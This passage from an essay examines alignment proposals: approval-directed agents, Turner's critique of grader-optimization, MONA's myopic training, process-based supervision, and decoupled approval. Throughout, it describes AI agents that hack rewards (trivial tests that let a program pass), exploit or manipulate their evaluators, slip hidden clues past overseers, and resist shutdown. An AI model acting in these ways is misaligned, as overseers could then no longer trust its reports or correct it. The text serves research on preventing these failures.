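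The curse also applies to scoring plans by predicted outcomes. Turner makes the same complaint about an agent that searches every possible plan for the one that scores highest on a fixed utility function. If that function counts the diamonds that will exist in 100 years, the highest-scoring plan may be one whose outcome the agent has forecast badly, or one that produces something the function wrongly counts as diamond.

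If ratings run from 0 to 1, as Hugh's do, no plan can score 10 million. Turner accepts that some good plans might then get the top rating, but he suspects that many bad ones would too. If ten good plans and ninety misleading ones all score 1, a planner that breaks the tie at random picks a misleading one nine times out of ten.

A known statistical remedy is to distrust very high ratings. In the normal example, halving every rating makes it accurate on average. But this leaves the ranking unchanged, so the search picks the same plan. The choice can change if the evaluator knows that some of its ratings are less reliable than others. The manager might halve her rating for any plan whose details she hasn't checked, which would put D at 0.45 and behind A. Turner replies in *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (2022) that estimates of reliability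 also contain mistakes, and that a wide search will find the plans where those mistakes are largest.

### Whole plans and single actions

The best defence of Christiano's proposal concerns the size of the search. A commenter on his 2014 essay imagined scanning Hugh, the overseer, perfectly and simulating a copy of him for each action that Arthur, the agent, could take. Each copy would indicate its approval on a dial. The commenter concluded that Arthur would find a sequence of actions whose description brainwashes Hugh. Another commenter replied that this happens only if Hugh rates whole sequences.

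At the misfire rate above, a search through the million whole plans in the earlier comparison is almost certain to pick a misfire. If the manager misfires on steps as often as on whole plans, the chance that the sixty single-stage options include any misfires is about 6%. However, harmless-looking steps can still add up to a harmful plan.

The same reply pointed out that a brainwashing sequence does its damage when somebody describes it to Hugh, and would do no harm when executed. That doesn't hold in general, because the search selects a plan for the effect of its description, and executing it could have any effect. The blackboard symbols are harmless, but carrying out plan D takes people off a waiting list.

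Turner concedes that the problem "should be pretty tame" when the set of actions is small, but he thinks this protection disappears if a single action can be three paragraphs of English. Even with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are $10^{900}$ ways to fill 300 words. Most are gibberish, but a smart agent would search the rest for text that misleads the person reading it.

Christiano's further defence was to make the agent's internal steps follow Hugh's approval too. One reader could not see how this avoided errors in Hugh's ratings instead of moving them down a level. Hugh could misjudge lines of thought too. But if the agent describes its thoughts honestly, Hugh could recognize "search for wording that fools Hugh" as bad more easily than he could the finished wording.

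### Whether the evaluator can keep up

Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against planners of the same intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is reasonably smarter than the planner. Both figures are personal estimates with no calculation behind them, and the small difference between them shows that he expects making the evaluator smarter to help only a little.

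Christiano planned to strengthen the overseer along with the agent. One reason for optimism is that checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one. Turner thinks this stops being true when the inventor knows how the checker works and is trying to get a high score. A planner that optimizes only for the manager's approval has no reason to offer an honest plan when a misleading one would score higher. Turner sees no reason for this problem to lessen as both sides get smarter.

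Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, thought that a careful evaluator could do better. Turner had imagined people with AI help spending 5,000 years judging a single plan, which impairs their thinking and makes them write down a huge number. Dai said that in their position he would spend the first 4,999 years improving himself and his AI helpers before looking at the plan. If he still wasn't sure that he could evaluate it safely, he would return an error code without reading it. Turner replied that the evaluator gets hacked unless the whole procedure is a perfectly robust function from plans to ratings. But Dai's evaluator only needs to be sure about the plans it agrees to read. It gives up good plans along with bad ones, as the manager does when she turns down plan B.

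Other proposed fixes change how the planner uses the ratings. It could accept any plan above a threshold, or pick at random from the top few per cent of some ordinary set of plans, a method known as quantilization. Turner objects that a random plan above a high threshold might still be a disaster, and that nobody knows which set of plans or which percentage would be safe. A reader suggested using many different evaluators and looking for plans on which they agree. Turner compares such designs to a toaster with a small refrigerator inside to cool the toast, and argues that the planner would still be trying to trick each evaluator.

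### What Turner would build instead

Turner wants developers to train agents that are like value-child. In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, he describes a value as a collection of influences on decisions, which he also calls shards. A person who values candy might have thousands of small habits, such as reaching for candy on seeing it or planning to get some when hungry. If one habit disappeared, such as salivating at the word "candy", the person would still value candy and would not start pursuing a distorted substitute. Turner concludes that values can be imperfect without disaster, because the agent isn't searching for whatever input activates them most strongly.

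He adds that an agent that can think about its own thinking will avoid fooling itself. For example, an agent that values diamonds could work on its methods for making them, or it could simulate hostile superintelligences that might persuade it that some worthless plan yields diamonds. It predicts that running the simulations would lead to fewer diamonds, so it works on its methods instead. A planner that seeks high evaluations has a reason to run the simulations, because being fooled raises the score.

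Value-child can still make mistakes. One of Turner's correspondents suggested that value-child might read some popular neuroscience, ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking, and die. Turner agreed that this could happen, and claims only that value-child does not go looking for such errors. To produce such an agent, he proposes taking a model that has already learned about the world and rewarding it when it collects diamonds. He says that this proposal has real open questions, and that he has no satisfactory algorithm for an agent that plans in the reflective way he describes.

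### The replies

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepted that an agent that searches a large space of plans will exploit errors in its evaluator, but he disagreed that this favours value-child. The mother still has to instil the right values, and she might get a son who values doing difficult things, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, developers might reward an agent for pictures of diamonds that they mistook for real diamonds. The agent would then value pictures and use all its intelligence to pursue them.

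Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect, and repeated that an agent can lose one of its habits without harm. Shah said he was worried about a wrong habit taking control of the planning, not about a missing one. This seems right, and the candy example doesn't address it. In that example, someone who no longer salivates at the word "candy" still wants candy. Shah's concern is closer to the case of someone who has learned to want the wrappers instead.

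Byrnes made a similar point from the programmer's side. If he programs an AI to value diamonds, the AI's idea of a diamond may differ from his. The AI could then find a way to make lots of diamonds that it considers clever but he considers an exploit. The design looks free of conflict only because it leaves out the programmer. Byrnes also suspected that Turner's real objection was to simple, unchanging evaluators that face an enormous range of plans. After they talked, Turner attributed most of the disagreement to his own unclear writing and clarified that having an evaluator is fine, as long as its output isn't the main thing the agent optimizes.

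A second group of replies concerned planning itself. One commenter suspected that Turner just wanted people not to build systems that search for high-scoring plans. The commenter argued that if such systems are useful, other people will build them, so somebody has to find out how to get the benefits safely. Dai added that an AI that gives up maximizing would lose in fair competition with one that doesn't. Turner thought the opposite, because an agent that searches everything wastes effort on defending itself against its own search. He told the first commenter that he didn't object to planning but had no proposal for getting the benefits of search without the risks. He also wrote that an agent like value-child "will kill you" if it has bad values.

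Turner had also pointed out that people usually consider two or three plans, not all of them. Shah replied that considering so few isn't safe in itself, because a process that reliably produces two or three excellent plans has already done a lot of selecting. Dai said that people search very little by this standard and still talk themselves into cults and crazy ideologies. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does, and would then run into as many dangerous ideas. Turner said this made him think dangerous ideas were more common than he had assumed, but he thought that in most such cases somebody else had shaped the idea to win people over.

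Charles Foster, who took Turner's side, argued most clearly that value-child might be easier to build. Designers of an agent that maximizes evaluations have to make it aim at the evaluator's output and also build an evaluator that it cannot exploit. For an agent that values diamonds, they only have to make it aim at diamonds. Shah answered that both designs depend on people being able to judge accurately what the AI proposes. Developers who can do that can both build a sound evaluator and avoid rewarding the wrong thing in training, and those who can't will fail with either design. He admitted that this was a loose argument. Training might work with judgements that are right 80% of the time, while an evaluator that the agent constantly tries to exploit might have to be right more than 99% of the time. If so, Foster's preference would be justified, but neither of them had evidence about the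 numbers.

Foster and Shah ended with similar views. Foster agreed that value-child's advantage was not obvious, though on balance he still found it more promising. Shah saw one advantage in maximizing evaluations, which is that an overseer who doesn't yet know whether she wants diamonds or sapphires can give the highest rating to a plan that helps her find out. Developers who instil a value have to choose one first. If he had to pick between the two designs for such tasks, he would pick the one that maximizes evaluations.

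Shah and Turner did not end up agreeing. Turner had sketched a planner in code that starts with an empty plan, generates a few changes, predicts their results and keeps a change if its diamond shard responds more strongly. Shah saw both a planner and an evaluator in the sketch. Turner thought they now at least agreed that approval-directed agents were grader-optimizers and his sketch was not. Shah said he had no coherent concept that would separate the two that way. Turner admitted that he was still somewhat confused about how to distinguish them, which was why he kept giving examples.

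## The case that approval works only with short-sighted training and ratings given in advance

Rohin Shah, who defended planners that maximize evaluations against some of Turner's criticisms, is also the senior author of the MONA paper, which makes a narrower claim than Christiano's. Farquhar and colleagues use short-sighted (myopic) training and ratings given in advance to limit reward hacking to a single step.

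Farquhar and colleagues call reward hacking multi-step when the agent must combine at least two steps to get the high score. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program and earns a reward if it passes them. The agent can write correct but trivial tests, then a program that does little except pass them. A chatbot that flatters its user in one reply commits a single-step hack, which MONA does not address.

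Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ that maximizes

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

Here r is the reward for a step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An action therefore gets credit for every reward it makes possible later. MONA trains the agent to maximize

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

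where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is foresight approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Nothing flows back from later steps.

Some invented numbers for the test-writing task show the effect.

| First step | Rating of the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Trivial tests | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

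Ordinary training, with γ = 1, favours trivial tests because they lead to a total reward of 1.6, compared with 1.3 for thorough tests. MONA trains the first step only on that step's reward, which is 0.8 for thorough tests and 0.6 for trivial ones, so it favours thorough tests. The reward for the program still trains the second step.

In a blog post on the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two ways an agent can learn to act for the future. Either somebody includes future benefit in the reward, or training credits the agent's actions with what happens later. MONA removes the second, so the agent has a reason to prepare for the future only in ways that make sense to the overseer. It also won't learn good strategies that she can't understand.

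The overseer only has to rate trivial tests a little lower than thorough ones; she doesn't have to realize what the trivial tests are for. When Daniel Filan interviewed David Lindner about the paper on his podcast in 2025, he asked what would happen if she rated them the same. Lindner said that training would then push the agent in neither direction, so it would follow its existing habits. Filan pointed out that the agent might well be in the habit of writing trivial tests, since they are the shortest and easiest to write. Lindner expects that real overseers will usually prefer the honest step at least slightly, because the preparations for a hack tend to look odd. So MONA can work without the overseer detecting the hack, but it still relies on her judgement of each step.

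### What the agent has a reason to influence

Farquhar and colleagues make the argument precise with causal influence diagrams. These are graphs of decision problems, with nodes for the agent's decisions, the quantities that count towards its score, and other relevant variables. Arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it could score higher by influencing that variable directly. Tom Everitt and colleagues showed in 2021 that a diagram with one decision allows a control incentive over a variable X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision to X and from X to something that counts towards the score.

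The theorem in the MONA paper applies this test to a single action $a_i$. In its diagram, $s_i$ is the state that the action affects at once. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, every later reward counts towards the score, and a path leads to each of them:

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$$

The agent therefore has a control incentive over every state and reward from step i to the end. Under MONA, only $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$ count when the agent chooses $a_i$. The action still changes later states, but no arrows lead from those states to either reward, so the agent has a control incentive only over $s_i$, $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$.

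A path shows only that an incentive is possible, and whether the agent gains by using it depends on the numbers. If a correct diagram has no path, the theorem rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are. The overseer has to rate the action before she sees the results. If she waits, the diagram needs an arrow from a later state back to $r^A_i$, and the agent again has a reason to influence that state, even though the training is still short-sighted.

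Under the theorem, the agent still has an incentive to influence its current approval rating. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of making a human rater believe that an action will lead to good outcomes. In the hospital, plan D got 0.9 because somebody had described deleting patients as "record validation". If the planner proposes the deletion as a single step with that description, MONA rewards the step.

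A trained agent might still pick up longer-term goals by accident, or choosing the step that looks best each time might happen to produce a multi-step hack. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks, because hacks that look good for a long time are hard to find without planning.

### Auditing a step before it happens

Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, sets out the idea as a procedure. He worked it out in a long exchange with Holden Karnofsky. It goes as follows:

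1. The AI thinks in isolation. It can't send data out or talk to anybody, though it may read a stored copy of the internet.
2. It proposes a step, which is either something for people to do or something a simple script can carry out, such as sending a particular email.
3. For a small share of proposals, the developers stop before anything happens and judge how reasonable the step looks, perhaps next to other steps the AI might have proposed.
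4. They use that judgement to update only the thinking that the AI has done since it completed its previous step. The update treats everything earlier as fixed.

When there is no audit, the step goes ahead and the AI starts thinking again.

Byrnes's example is a project to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensors that some cars use to measure distance. The AI might think for five hours and then propose an email to a supplier. The auditors may have no idea what it was thinking, but the procedure only requires them to rate the email. If an unaudited email contains a small false claim that gets the supplier to lower its price, the lower price doesn't affect the training. Ordinary training could reward the lie because the project went better, then reward a slightly bolder lie, and so on until the AI was good at gaining power by deception.

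The isolation serves the same purpose as MONA's definition of a step, under which a step ends as soon as the agent receives a reward or a response it could react to. Both prevent the agent from acting on the world and learning from the result within the stretch of behaviour that the developers are training.

Byrnes illustrates how strange such an agent's motives would be by asking the reader to imagine writing an email in the sincere belief that the world will end just before they press Send. Their boss will then decide whether sending it would have been right, and send them to heaven or hell accordingly. The world doesn't end, but they believe the same thing about every email after it. Even a lazy or corrupt employee doesn't think this way, because he knows he will see his boss again next week.

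### Why the ratings must not be added up

Many training methods rate individual steps and then train the agent to maximize the sum of the ratings. Lindner told Filan that this is what people now usually mean by "process supervision". Summing the ratings fails because it gives early steps credit for later ratings, which brings back the incentive for multi-step hacks. It also fails because it counts the same future benefit more than once.

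Suppose an agent stands beside a locked door with a key on the floor. The overseer gives 0.5 for picking up the key, because that makes it possible to open the door. Dropping the key earns 0. Opening the door earns 1 and ends the task. An agent trained on each rating separately picks up the key, because that earns more than doing nothing, and then opens the door, because that earns more than dropping the key.

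An agent trained to maximize the total gets only 1.5 if it picks up the key and opens the door. If it has 20 steps, it can get 6 by picking up and dropping the key nine times, then picking it up once more and opening the door on the last step. With no time limit, it never opens the door. Each 0.5 was a sensible estimate of what holding the key was worth, but the agent collects it every time it picks up the key, even though there is only one door to open.

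Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) analyse this mistake in general in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. They distinguish a state's reward, which is how good it is in itself, from its value, which also includes the rewards likely to follow. In their example, an agent moves between three states. The common state has a reward of 0, and an agent that tries to leave it succeeds with only a small probability ε at each step. If it succeeds, it reaches a state that is only a means, with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the end that people want, which has a large reward M, and from there it returns to the common state.

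With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the values work out as follows, with the common state set to zero.

| State | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | about 97 |
| End | 100 | about 99 |

An agent that compares values one step at a time behaves well. It leaves the common state if it can, and once it reaches the means it moves on, because moving on has a value of 99 and staying has a value of 97. But if training treats these values as rewards and maximizes their average over time, the agent stays at the means. Staying brings 97 at every step, while moving on brings an average of about 2, because the agent then spends most of its time waiting in the common state. The true average reward for staying is −1, the lowest possible, while the best policy would earn about 0.97.

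Even a little value mixed into the reward can cause this. Marklund and colleagues define a faulty reward $\hat r$ by

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

where $V_*$ is the value under the best policy, β is the degree of mixing, and the constants c > 0 and k only rescale and shift the reward. They prove that for any fixed minimum degree of mixing above zero, the agent ends up with the worst possible average once M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof covers only the three-state example. They expect similar trouble wherever the agent can seldom revisit the states people want but can easily stay in poorly rewarded states that lead to them. They also think their definition of mixing is probably too strict for real cases.

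People's judgements seem likely to mix in value in this way. Marklund and colleagues imagine Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream and may either like the taste or hate it but want to be healthy. They prove that if people choose between single moves by the value of where each move leads, a common method of learning rewards from choices recovers the value instead of the reward. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) suggests fixing this by assuming that people's choices depend on both reward and value, and learning the two separately.

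Marklund and colleagues also describe a real case from a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key, but the trained agent went to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Its reward, learned from professional transcripts, might count each short period in which a patient resists a compulsion. A cured patient stops coming, so the therapist could score more by repeating the short exercises forever.

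Ratings can be designed so that they are safe to add up. The overseer could deduct 0.5 for dropping the key, so that picking it up and dropping it again would earn a total of zero. The deduction fits the definition of foresight approval as an improvement in future prospects, since dropping the key makes them worse. But an overseer who can't give negative ratings can't make this deduction, and one who is generous to harmless-looking actions may not think of it. Marklund and colleagues mention a 1999 method for building such rewards. They also cite a finding that the best policies stay the same when each action's reward is its shortfall from the best available action. However, agents did poorly in experiments where the ratings only approximated that shortfall.

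Even perfectly designed ratings would remove only the double counting. An agent trained on the sum of those ratings would still have a reason to write trivial tests now to earn an easy reward later.

### Where the rating comes from

An overseer who rates an action in advance can still arrive at the rating in many ways. Farquhar and colleagues list six, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer rates an action | What can go wrong |
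|---|---|
| She predicts how she would finish the task herself and asks whether the action helps | She rejects plans that she couldn't carry out |
| She predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | She misjudges it |
| She asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or research team | The predictor foresees a high reward but doesn't mention that it comes from a hack |
| She finishes the task herself, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward she gets | The action nudges her into completing a hack without knowing it |
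| She lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent has almost the same incentives as in ordinary training |
| She lets the agent finish it in reality and copies the usual calculation | The method is ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second to be the right choice in many cases, because people can often judge a plan they couldn't have devised. The fourth can fail even if a fixed copy of an AI model finishes the task instead of the overseer, as happened in one of their experiments.

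The prediction market shows that an overseer can approve a hack even when nobody waits for results. Suppose an agent has to summarize loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, and then decide on the loans from its summaries. Suppose also that nationality predicts which decisions are rewarded. If the agent hides a clue to the nationality in a summary, some traders may notice and bet on a high reward. The overseer sees the resulting high price and approves the summary, rewarding a hack she doesn't know about.

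Farquhar and colleagues prove a result that raises the same worry. If approval perfectly forecasts all the later reward that the best policy would earn, MONA produces a policy that is optimal for the total reward. They present this as proof that short-sighted training can in principle do as well as any other. But if the reward is flawed, the optimal policy may be a hack. In the test-writing table, an overseer who correctly forecasts the reward for the program and adds it to her rating gives 1.6 to trivial tests and 1.3 to thorough ones, so MONA learns to write trivial tests.

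Filan raised a related objection from Richard Ngo's 2020 essay *Arguments against myopic training*. Suppose an AI is writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines the finished book and gives a high rating because she expects it to sell well. She may not notice that the book she is imagining would be propaganda for AI. The AI is then rewarded for the first step of a bad multi-step plan, even though it is trained to look only one step ahead.

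Lindner agreed with Filan that such a plan could be optimal under MONA, but he thought training was unlikely to find it. The overseer would have to foresee the good-looking result without seeing what was wrong with how it came about. If she foresees neither, she doesn't reward the first step, and if she foresees both, she rejects it. Lindner thought a person who thinks the plan through would rarely foresee only the result, though he accepted that this could happen with prediction markets. Filan suggested that the AI might also set up some other optimizer, such as a company or a program, that the overseer trusts to meet its target without knowing how. Lindner called this the key problem in choosing an approval signal and said he had no general answer.

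Foresight approval therefore requires more than rating an action before it happens. The overseer also has to consider how the action would bring about its result. A forecast that covers only how good the result will look makes her worse at this, however accurate it is.

### Decoupled approval

Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed an earlier design, decoupled approval, in 2020. It is meant for an agent whose actions can corrupt the feedback it receives. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and receives a rating of the other.

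Suppose an agent can file a report, which deserves 0.8, or tamper with the rating form, which deserves 0. Tampering adds 1 to whatever rating comes next. If the agent asks about the action it has just taken, the report gets 0.8 and tampering gets 1, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose it asks about an independently drawn action, and let p be the share of steps on which it tampers. The average ratings are

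$$\text{report: } 0.8 + p \qquad\qquad \text{tampering: } 0 + p$$

The corruption raises both ratings equally, and the report stays 0.8 ahead whatever p is.

The method can fail if the corruption favours one answer. In the earlier example, Hugh approves of Arthur's threat only out of fear. Decoupled questions don't solve the problem there, because the threat still scores higher than the report if Arthur already makes the threat more than 80% of the time.

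Decoupled approval thus protects a rating from the action the agent is taking at the time. MONA is meant to stop the agent from choosing a step now because it will make later rewards easier to get. Byrnes's procedure gives some of the same protection as decoupling, but more simply, by having auditors judge an action before it has had any effect. The designs have a common history, since Shah and Lindner both credit Uesato with some of the ideas behind MONA. Farquhar and colleagues say decoupled approval is similar to MONA but makes stronger assumptions.

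### How large a step can be

MONA turns multi-step hacking into single-step hacking, which helps only if single steps are easier to judge and less dangerous. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah assume that both are true. A single step gives the agent fewer ways to deceive its overseer or damage her instruments. A long series of steps can lead to situations that no person has seen, where nobody can tell what an action will do. Developers can also choose steps small enough that none of them has much effect, so a single-step hack is more likely to be useless than disastrous.

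Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to use the largest step they can evaluate accurately, while keeping it safely below the size at which one step could do unacceptable harm. That step might be a long stretch of work for a weak agent but very short for a strongly superhuman one, and they admit that nobody knows how short.

Lindner suggested in the interview that developers should work out how quickly a model could cause a catastrophe or set up a plan they couldn't undo, and test how well their overseers judge steps of different lengths. An overseer with AI help might be able to judge longer steps. He described a research agent whose approach somebody judges after an hour of work, instead of judging its results after a day. He noted that developers who train chatbots on human ratings typically optimize one response at a time, which is already close to MONA.

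Shah would relax the rule about results for an AI that uses a computer by letting the overseer see the screen straight after an action, because this seems safe and would prevent silly mistakes. If an action is only a single click, he says developers should use much larger steps, perhaps of about 100 clicks each.

Developers can also train the agent to maximize reward over more steps. One variant of MONA adds up the immediate rewards over several steps, then adds a single approval rating for the state the agent has reached. This gives the agent some ability to plan ahead from experience without ever adding one approval rating to another. Farquhar and colleagues expect that training over more steps will make an agent more capable and multi-step hacks more likely, but they show that there are exceptions. In one small decision problem, an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total of 91, while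 one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

The hospital manager needs foresight even when she rates smaller steps. MONA gives the planner no reason to split plan C into harmless-looking steps to fool her, but she could still approve such steps one by one.

### How dangerous the remaining manipulation is

Byrnes agrees that the procedure trains the AI to propose steps that look better to people than they are. He expects the AI to explain clearly at first why it proposes each step. The explanations would gradually become more elaborate and turn into subtle manipulation, then into disinformation where the auditors can't check the facts.

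According to Byrnes, Karnofsky answers that overselling a step isn't the kind of habit that leads to an AI escaping human control. Byrnes tentatively agrees, because an AI that manipulates auditors into giving one proposal a high score seems to him much less dangerous than one that manipulates them into helping it escape. He concludes that the procedure solves the limited problem it is meant for, which is training that rewards small grabs for power until they become large ones.

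In Shah's mild example of a bad approval, an inattentive overseer might approve of an agent clicking on "Menu" when it should be booking a table. She can then approve of it going back, and she is unlikely to repeat the mistake right away. Shah expects such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful. His example concerns a fairly weak system with no skill at misleading anyone, so we can't infer much from it about an AI that has spent its whole training learning what persuades its auditors.

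This case worries Byrnes. During hours of private thinking, an AI can improve its score by working out in detail how the audit of each possible proposal would go. He calls this a rather specific and benign form of manipulation, but he fears that the skill will generalize to other kinds. The same training rewards planning ahead, inventing new strategies and knowing what it is confused about. An AI that had acquired long-term goals could use all these skills to make one of its proposals the first step in a plan that nobody could reverse.

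Karnofsky thinks such goals are noticeably less likely to cause trouble if training has never rewarded the pursuit of unintended results, while Byrnes still sees them as a massive unsolved problem. They agree about what the audits reward but not about what else the AI will learn from them. Byrnes says he would stop worrying if each step allowed only a little private thinking, but he would then doubt that the AI could do much useful work.

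## Whether an approval-scored planner still prefers some world states to others

Byrnes and Karnofsky agree that their audits reward an AI for how its next step looks, not for what happens afterwards. The AI could still have preferences about outcomes, and even a planner without them might produce plans that are just as dangerous.

### Preferences inherited from the overseer

In his 2014 essay, Christiano says that Hugh, the overseer, should rate one action more highly than another if he expects it to have better consequences.

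Suppose the hospital manager rates each plan by how many percentage points she expects it to cut from real waiting by December. She expects the evening clinics (plan A) to cut 20 points. She gives the unfamiliar scheduling rule (plan B) a 30% chance of cutting 40 points and otherwise expects nothing from it, so she rates it 12. She rates striking off patients (plan C) 0. Her approval ranking is then the same as her ranking of the plans by expected December outcome, and the planner adopts it.

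Her foresight can also lead the planner to propose taking control away from people. Say she thinks there is a 25% chance that the finance director will cancel the clinics in June, which would halve their effect to 10 points. The clinics are then worth 17.5 points to her on average. A contract that stops him from cancelling would restore the full 20. If she cares only about waiting times in December, she rates the plan with the contract more highly, so the planner proposes it and behaves as if it had a goal to protect, even though nobody gave it one.

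Such a planner still differs from one that pursues short waiting times directly, partly because it relies on the manager's forecasts. It may know that plan B would cut waiting by 40 points, but it goes by her figure of 12. If it also knew that a familiar plan would lead to exactly the same state of the world in December, a preference over world states would make it indifferent between the two. Instead, it would pick the familiar plan because the manager expects more from it. So its ranking depends only on end states when they are weighted by her probabilities rather than its own.

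The planner also gains nothing from results that the manager can't foresee. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes says that an AI trained on audits has an interest in the consequences of its actions only because its boss might anticipate them and have an opinion. Suppose the contract would also put the planner in charge of the clinics' budget, and the manager hasn't noticed. A planner that aimed to minimize waiting would count control of the budget as an advantage. The approval-scored planner has no reason to seek that control or to avoid it.

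Finally, the manager rates each step afresh. If she decides in June that longer appointments matter more than a short list, the planner's next proposals follow her new view, and it had no reason in March to stop her from changing her mind. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* describes an AI that lacks this flexibility and prefers whatever future states its overseer would prefer. Such an AI might resist shutdown, kill its overseer, take her brain apart to learn exactly what she wanted, and then create it. A manager who rated that plan beforehand would be very unlikely to approve it.

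Her ratings can also depend on how the planner gets its results. Suppose it could get the contract signed by persuading the finance director openly or by hiding the no-cancellation clause in an appendix. She expects either method to work and to leave the hospital in the same state by December, but she deducts 5 points from the second for deceit.

| Step | Cut in waiting she expects | Her rating |
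|---|---|---|
| Leave the director free to cancel | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Persuade him openly | 20 | 20 |
| Hide the clause | 20 | 15 |

The ranking no longer depends only on end states, but most of each rating still comes from the outcome in December, and a large enough gain there can outweigh the deduction. If the director were certain to cancel and nobody could persuade him otherwise, leaving him free to cancel would be worth 10 points, and hiding the clause would rank first with 15.

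Byrnes's sketch of a safer paperclip maximizer has the same mixed structure. He thinks a capable AI would not remove the part of its motivation that protects human control, because it would have to plan the change, and the plan would score very badly on that part. He admits that this argument doesn't cover an AI that changes itself by accident.

### Whether everything is a preference about the world

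Any planner that picks the top-scoring plan maximizes some utility function, but so does every other system, so this doesn't show that an approval-scored planner still prefers some world states to others. In a 2018 post that Byrnes cites, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah notes that any behavior is optimal under some set of preferences over complete histories of the universe.

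A simple construction shows why. Take a program that answers every question with "evening clinics". Let h be a complete history of the world, and define

$$u(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the program gives that answer every time in } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The program always achieves the maximum utility of 1, so it maximizes a utility function even though it has no preferences about clinics or anything else. An approval-directed agent also maximizes some utility function, but this doesn't show that it prefers some world states to others.

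The question is meaningful only if it is about what the search itself maximizes. For a planner with a separate evaluator, engineers could test this by changing what the planner believes about a result while keeping its prediction of the manager's rating the same. If the planner learns that the evening clinics won't reduce waiting, outcome-scored search drops plan A, but approval-scored search keeps it as long as the planner predicts that the manager would still rate it highly. This difference disappears if the manager judges plans using all the planner's information, as Christiano hopes Hugh can, because her rating then changes along with the planner's forecast.

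In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes originally contrasted preferences over future states with preferences over "trajectories", meaning whole courses of events. One commenter objected that a course of events is also a consequence in the physical world, and mentioned Alex Turner's finding that preferences over trajectories would lead to even more power-seeking than preferences over states. Byrnes replaced "trajectories" with "other kinds of preferences" because readers had found the original term confusing.

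The same commenter argued that being able to switch an AI off is a fact about what would happen if somebody tried, not about what does happen. Byrnes offered a ranking that he thought captured this. The best outcome is that he doesn't press the switch, the next best is that he presses it and the AI stops, and the worst is that he presses it and the AI carries on. The commenter replied that an AI with this ranking would have a reason to keep him away from the switch. The ranking requires only that pressing and stopping go together, but Byrnes wants pressing to cause stopping.

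Byrnes then suggested scoring complete histories, with low scores for any in which the AI manipulates people. The score could even depend on what the AI's own algorithm is trying to do. The commenter saw a problem of self-reference. Suppose the best history is one in which the AI simply follows the rule "return every favour". An AI that settles on that rule by searching through many strategies has done more than follow the rule, so it hasn't produced the history it was aiming for.

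The commenter also pointed out that physics is reversible, so the exact final state of the universe determines everything that came before. A ranking of exact final states could therefore reproduce almost any ranking of histories. To keep the two kinds of ranking distinct, end states have to be described coarsely, in terms of things like the waiting list, the patients and the accounts. People normally talk about outcomes this way, and it is enough to separate open persuasion from the hidden clause.

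Approval ratings can depend on even more than the course of events. Write h(p) for what would happen if somebody carried out plan p. A ranking of histories has to satisfy

$$h(p) = h(q) \;\Rightarrow\; p \sim q$$

Plan C and its relabelled version, plan D, involve the same phone calls and deletions, but the manager rates C at 0.1 and D at 0.9. If the planner only predicts her ratings and nobody ever shows her the descriptions, the two plans produce identical histories but still get different ratings. So approval-scored search doesn't necessarily rank histories, even in the commenter's broad sense, because its scores also depend on wording. This isn't reassuring, since plan D gets approved because of its wording.

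The more the overseer's ratings depend on later states of the world, the more the planner will try to protect particular results. Byrnes doesn't expect that dependence to disappear in powerful AI. In a note added to his post, he criticizes people who think they can build an advanced AI that never acts on preferences about the distant future.

### Planning inside the predictor

So far we have assumed that the planner knows how the manager would rate each plan. In practice, some component has to predict her ratings, and that component may need to plan too. To predict what she would conclude about a new staff rota after several hours of thought, it has to choose which facts to look up and which calculations to run. It makes those choices to predict accurately, which is itself a goal.

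The predictor might also estimate the overseer's approval by inferring what she wants and working out which plans would achieve it. Suppose it is very good at planning but bad at inferring aims, and wrongly infers that she wants a short recorded waiting list. It will then predict high approval for plan C. As long as recorded waiting rises and falls with real waiting, its predictions will look accurate and nobody will notice the mistake. The predictor will then contain the wrong goal that approval scoring was supposed to avoid.

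A predictor doesn't need this machinery for every judgement. Simple statistical models predict much of human behaviour without any planning, and pattern recognition might be enough to predict a quick judgement of a familiar plan, but it is less likely to be enough for a judgement reached after two weeks of research. This is awkward for Christiano, because the long, well-staffed deliberation that makes Hugh's imagined ratings trustworthy also makes them harder to predict without planning.

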